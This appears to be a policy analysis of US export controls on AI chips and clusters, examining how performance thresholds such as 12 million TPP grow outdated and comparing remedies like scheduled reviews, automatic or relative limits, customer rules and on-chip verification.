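The controls have made their own effects harder to judge. Before the controls were tightened, Chinese centres entered their best machines in a public ranking. Afterwards the centres had a reason to hide those machines, and they now have a reason to publicise only machines that show independence from American suppliers. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. No public ranking shows how much computing time Chinese weapons designers get, although hindering those designers was one of the original aims of the controls.

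Stockpiles delay the effect of an export control by a year or more. The foreign memory in Huawei's 2026 chips was largely bought in 2024, and a laboratory that bought a refrigerator before the controls can use it for many years. Announcing a control in advance lengthens the delay, because buyers rush to order before it takes effect.

State funding could also explain almost every Chinese success. CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* traces the country's quantum research to more than 20 years of steady public investment. It also describes three regional funds, launched in December 2025, that each aim to invest 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in quantum technology and other strategic fields. Some of this spending is a response to American controls and some would have happened anyway, but the Chinese government has no reason to distinguish the two publicly.

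For AI chips, 2027 should be a better test than any year so far, because the stockpile of foreign memory should be gone. If Huawei's output then falls towards 1% of Nvidia's, the memory control will be the most likely reason. If it does not, either Chinese memory factories will have improved faster than Epoch AI expects or smugglers will have supplied much more than it assumes.

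## How could a limit be kept current as hardware improves?

A fixed limit can fail in three ways as hardware improves. It can begin to cover ordinary products, as the 29 WT limit was about to do with database servers. It can miss new designs that score low on the chosen measure. For example, Nvidia's B300 board reaches only 3 WT, and the qubit table leaves out logical qubits. Manufacturers can also design chips just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. Raising the limit solves only the first problem. The measure would still miss the new designs, and manufacturers could design chips just below the new limit as easily as below the old one.

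### How quickly chips outgrow a limit

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated growth rates by fitting exponential curves to the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips. They used theoretical peak speeds, as the export rules do. Without sparsity, speed rose by 62% a year at 16 bits and 51% at 32 bits. Memory bandwidth rose by only 23% a year, doubling about every 3.4 years.

They also calculated that under the US limits of January 2025, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that buyers in China could get. Approval of the H200 reduced the gap to 3.54 times. Measured in TPP per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57. But if the H200 remains the best chip available to China, the gap will widen again. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, would widen the TPP gap to almost nine times. If the gap grows by 62% a year, it would return to 23.6 times about four years after the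 B300's release.

The performance of AI clusters grows faster than that of individual chips because owners also buy more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled a dataset of 500 AI systems from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, the TOP500 and other public sources. It calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing by a factor of about 1.6. Power demand doubled every year, and hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so its totals are unreliable, but the growth rates should be more reliable because they depend on the largest systems, which are harder to hide.

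These rates give a rough idea of how many chips will reach the two main American limits in two and four years:

| Limit and assumed growth | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP, at 62% a year | 223 | 85 | 32 |
| 200 petaflops in single precision, at 51% a year | 2,667 | 1,160 | 510 |
| 200 petaflops in single precision, at 4% a year | 2,667 | 2,470 | 2,290 |

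The projection starts from the B300, at 54,000 TPP and 75 teraflops in single precision, and assumes TPP grows as fast as 16-bit speed. The supercomputer limit has two rows because Del Sozzo and colleagues count Nvidia's TF32 format as 32-bit arithmetic, but the legal definition probably doesn't. Ordinary single-precision speed rose by only about 4% a year between the H100 and the B300, although Rubin's preliminary figure is much higher.

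The number of chips needed to reach the data-centre threshold will fall quickly in either case. By the end of 2030, 32 chips would be enough, and they would fit in four servers. The number may fall even faster, because Rubin's preliminary figures already match the estimate for 2028. Starting from Rubin, it would take 33 chips in 2028 and 13 in 2030. The cost of reaching the threshold should also halve about every two years, since 16-bit speed per dollar has grown by 41% a year.

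Meanwhile the largest clusters will move further beyond the threshold. Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and about 3.2 billion TPP, or 264 times the threshold. Pilz and colleagues expect that, if the trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second at 16 bits. That would be 320 billion TPP, almost 27,000 times the threshold. The system would need 9 gigawatts of power, and they consider power the main obstacle to continued growth.

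### Scheduled reviews

The simplest remedy is to require officials to reconsider a limit on a fixed date. As early as 1997, officials, companies and academics wanted a review of MTOPS every two years. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body monitor AI hardware and that governments keep renegotiating the thresholds. The Semiconductor Industry Association wants BIS to discuss technical limits with its advisory committees and remove controls that are no longer justified.

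For the data-centre rule, BIS could publish an annual estimate of how many current chips equal 12 million TPP and what kind of customer uses that many. Companies could ask for this during the comment period on the rule, which National Law Review expects to run until 19 January 2027.

A two-year cycle would have brought the supercomputer definition up for review in October 2024 and October 2026. At the second review, officials would have had to consider a leading AI chip with very little double-precision performance, and could have decided whether TF32 and emulated speeds count toward the limit. But a review needs reliable evidence. In 2002, the White House raised the limit for ordinary computers after a review that relied on an incorrect industry forecast.

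Delay is the main objection. The last increase in the APP limit took effect fifteen months after Wassenaar's members agreed on it. If AI chips get 62% faster each year, they become about 80% faster in that time. BIS can act much more quickly alone. In November 2026, it released the remote-access rule three days before the rule took effect. But when BIS acts this way, allies may take months or years to adopt matching rules, and companies have little chance to point out mistakes beforehand.

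The EU's AI Act has a similar problem with its training-compute threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the European Commission must update the criteria as technology changes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the act has no automatic formula for these updates, and cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Ansari also reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, raising the threshold tenfold would offset only about 20 months of growth.

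### Automatic increases

A formula would avoid the delay, but governments would have to agree on a growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that 16-bit speed grows 62% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 36% from a wider range of chips. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, implies a higher rate of 138% a year because it is based on comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones.

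Suppose BIS had raised its original chip limit of 4,800 every year from October 2022, and set aside performance density:

| Annual increase | Limit in October 2026 | Nvidia chips below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 16,400 TPP | H100 and H200 |
| 62% | 33,300 TPP | H100 and H200, with the B200 just above it |
| 138% | 154,000 TPP | All of them, including Rubin |

The rate would therefore have determined whether China could buy Nvidia's best chips. Buyers could also work out years in advance when a particular chip would become available, and manufacturers could design products for that date.

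A better version might raise the limit automatically unless BIS cancels the increase. BIS would announce the new limit six months ahead and would have to publish its reasons for any cancellation. This would prevent limits from becoming outdated through neglect, while letting BIS respond to evidence that the extra speed is dangerous. It would also require the government to justify blocking an increase, whereas in the 1990s the President had to justify making one to Congress.

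### Limits relative to the best hardware

Pilz and colleagues used a moving limit in their research, counting a system as an AI supercomputer only if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. In January 2019, the leader was Summit, an American machine with 27,648 older Nvidia chips, so the minimum was equivalent to about 276 of those chips. By March 2025, the minimum was equivalent to 2,000 H100s, or about 32 million TPP. Regulators could define the data-centre threshold in the same way, which would set it at 3.2 billion TPP under the projection for June 2030.

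The same idea could apply to single chips. The limit of 4,800 TPP that BIS set in October 2022 was about 30% of the H100's score, but it is only 9% of the B300's. If BIS had kept the limit at 30% of the best Nvidia chip's score, it would now be about 16,200 TPP, just above the H200's score. The government did something close to this in January 2026, when it allowed case-by-case review of the H200 without changing the limit. Once Rubin was on sale, the 30% limit would rise to 42,000 TPP and no longer restrict the B200 either.

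Some American rules already use relative limits on quantity. Under the January 2026 policy, a product's sales to China can be at most half of its American sales, so the allowance grows with the market. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the share of its chips that a large data-centre company could keep in any one country outside the allied group. But the rule's cap of 790 million TPP per country was fixed for three years. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a country could have increased its cap by up to 100% by giving the United States security commitments. If the country spent the same amount on chips each year, falling computing prices would have used up that increase in two years.

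To set a relative limit, regulators need reliable information about the leading hardware. China kept its two exascale machines out of the public ranking, and an American company might also prefer to keep its largest cluster secret. Regulators could avoid this problem by basing the limit only on products on sale, but the limit would then ignore custom chips that companies make for themselves.

### Does the danger change as hardware improves?

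The deeper objection to a relative limit is that it rises even if the danger stays the same. If a weapons laboratory needs 100 petaflops for a certain simulation, it will still need 100 petaflops when American machines are ten times faster. On this view, officials should raise a limit only if they have evidence that the extra computing power would not help with anything dangerous. GAO repeatedly asked for such evidence in the 1990s, and the agencies rarely had it.

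This is a good argument against automatic increases, but it doesn't show that a fixed limit keeps the danger constant. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the same result. Estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell by a factor of hundreds in seven years with no change in hardware. The same thing happens in AI. Take a Chinese customer that rents 758 H100s, just over the data-centre threshold, and trains at 40% of their peak speed. It could perform the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek's V3 model in about 127 days. Now assume, purely for illustration, that better methods halve the operations needed each year:

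- after two years, the same hardware would train an equally capable model in about 32 days
- after four years, it would take about 8 days
- to keep the time at 127 days, BIS would have to cut the threshold to 3 million TPP after two years and 750,000 after four

On the earlier projection, two chips would reach 750,000 TPP by the end of 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore limit buyers to fewer chips while allowing those chips to do more. A threshold low enough to hold capability constant would soon cover equipment that no government could track.

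Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help the developers with the most computing power, who will generally stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. They conclude that governments need only control the frontier as it moves. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to preserve a lead, but less so for codebreaking or weapons design, where an attacker may need only a certain level of capability and a stronger model elsewhere may not prevent the harm. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing might turn out to be dangerous, in which case they would rely on intelligence agencies and the police.

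Changes in how developers improve models can also make a measure less suitable. Caputo argued in early 2025 that rules based on the scale of initial training would become less effective as companies gained more from "reasoning", which uses extra computing while a model answers. This problem is more serious for the AI Act's limit on training operations than for the 12 million TPP threshold, which counts chips regardless of the stage of AI work they are used for. However, the shift toward reasoning does make memory speed more important when choosing chip limits.

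### Foreign supply and mass-market products

Officials could compare a product with what the buyer can get elsewhere instead of with the best American one. The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that BIS should take foreign availability into account so that controls do not create new competitors. It says that if a control covers only the most advanced products, a foreign rival has to invest heavily to win a small and constantly moving market, whereas a control on less advanced products gives the rival a large market and a reason to invest. The association represents companies that want to sell to China, but the growth of Huawei's domestic sales gives its argument some support.

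The 1979 test of foreign availability would not have required BIS to release the H200, because China could not get enough chips of comparable quality elsewhere. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's. In the late 1990s, the same test would have justified slower increases in the limit for ordinary computers, because GAO found few foreign suppliers.

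Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any restriction can preserve a lead for long. They point to Britain's failure to stop its textile machinery from spreading to America and continental Europe during the first industrial revolution. The comparison is weaker for AI chips, because a rival needs large factories and equipment from a few foreign companies as well as know-how. It still suggests measuring foreign supply repeatedly, because a product that fails a test in 2026 could pass the same test in 2030.

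Commerce once objected that some American products are uncontrollable even if no foreign company makes them. The Semiconductor Industry Association's answer is a mass-market exclusion, under which BIS would exempt chips that anyone can buy from retail stock and install without much help, as an existing rule does for software. This would probably have exempted Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of 5,285.

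A buyer could still assemble 2,271 of these cards and have more than 12 million TPP. Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think governments could exempt consumer cards, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a company or state collecting them in large numbers. Slow connections between the cards would also make them less useful for training large models. The exemption therefore poses less risk from large developers than from a small group that needs only a few cards.

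### Several measures at once

Adding measures can help a limit cover designs that a single number misses, but the effect depends on how the rule combines them. Nvidia's A800 escaped the 2022 chip limit because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both of two thresholds. A rule covering chips that exceeded either threshold would have included the A800, but also many gaming cards.

BIS did not use memory bandwidth when it rewrote the limit in October 2023. If it had also covered any data-centre chip with memory faster than the H100's 3,350 gigabytes per second, the H20, at 4,000, would have needed a licence from the start rather than from April 2025. Nvidia might have responded with a version that had slower memory, but it would have been worse at running AI models, which was the H20's main strength.

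Measures also become outdated at different speeds. The January 2026 policy has ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A chip that started at the H200's level and improved at the average rates would pass the TPP ceiling in about seven months and the memory ceiling in about eighteen. Adding measures therefore creates more numbers to review and more ways for an ordinary product to exceed a limit. But regulators can reduce the work by choosing measures that change slowly, such as memory bandwidth or power. Pilz and colleagues found that the amount of computing leading AI systems did per watt grew by a factor of only 1.34 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt limit on data centres would allow about 1.8 times as much computing after two years, whereas a fixed number of chips would allow 2.6 times as much.

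### Rules about customers and uses

BIS's November 2026 rule relies partly on who the customer is, which does not change when chips get faster. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that needs no licence must still warn the recipient that they would need a licence to use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. Later owners therefore cannot easily claim that they didn't know about the requirement.

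Exporters may not be able to tell which kind of customer they have, as with the separate limits for military and civilian buyers in 1996. The Semiconductor Industry Association has asked BIS to define a company's headquarters as the country under whose laws it was formed, because exporters otherwise have to judge where a business is really based and whether it has moved. This definition would be easy to check, but a Chinese group could get around it by forming a company in Singapore. BIS therefore also looks at a company's ultimate parent and at who controls it, directly or indirectly.

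A customer can also divide its work among several cloud providers. If a Chinese company rents 300 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, it has over 14 million TPP, but no provider supplies more than 12 million. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The rented capacity here would come to 7.9 million H100-hours a year, but detecting that total would require the providers to share their records with one another or with a regulator.

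Software can help identify what customers are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers using signs such as power use and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. For the American rule, the classifiers would also have to distinguish a chatbot from an exempt recommender system, which is harder than distinguishing AI from other computing.

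There is also a legal objection. WilmerHale writes that BIS appears to be claiming wider authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by regulating a service that foreign companies provide. BIS can reply that it is exercising its existing power to restrict the use of American-controlled chips. If a court rejected that reply, rules based on the chips' technical features would still stand, which is a practical reason to have both those rules and rules on services.

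### Verification built into chips

A chip that could report or limit its own use would let governments change a restriction after a sale. Aarne and Petrie describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip checks what the chip is doing. The processor could produce evidence for an inspector or block work that breaks an agreed rule. For example, BIS could license H200s for a Chinese data centre on condition that they never work together in clusters above a certain size. If that limit later seemed too high or too low, BIS could change it with a software update, without replacing the chips.

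Ansari compares three ways to measure a chip's work:

- Designers could scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total, but every circuit would be exposed to tampering.
- They could put one security processor in a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but an attacker who breaks it defeats the whole system, and checking all traffic could slow the chip down.
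- They could adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. This would be cheapest and least secure, because their designers intended them for finding faults.

Location checks might have exposed many of the chips smuggled into China. They would not have stopped Chinese companies from openly renting chips abroad.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objects that nobody could track the more than one trillion semiconductors shipped each year, but governments would need to track only AI chips, which number in the millions. Its other objection, that buyers would avoid American chips for fear of surveillance, is harder to answer. Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs, joint development by rival countries, or two security processors from different blocs, both of which must authorize the chip before it works. They also propose random inspections. If someone had secretly altered 1,000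 chips and inspectors checked one in every 1,000, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

The more immediate problem is that on-chip metering would take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, metering would be widespread some time between 2032 and the end of 2034. If chips keep getting 62% faster each year, they would by then be roughly 14 to 48 times as fast as today's. Ansari also warns that the approach depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last. Millions of AI chips without the mechanism would already be in use, so Aarne and Petrie want governments to count them and recall some for conversion.
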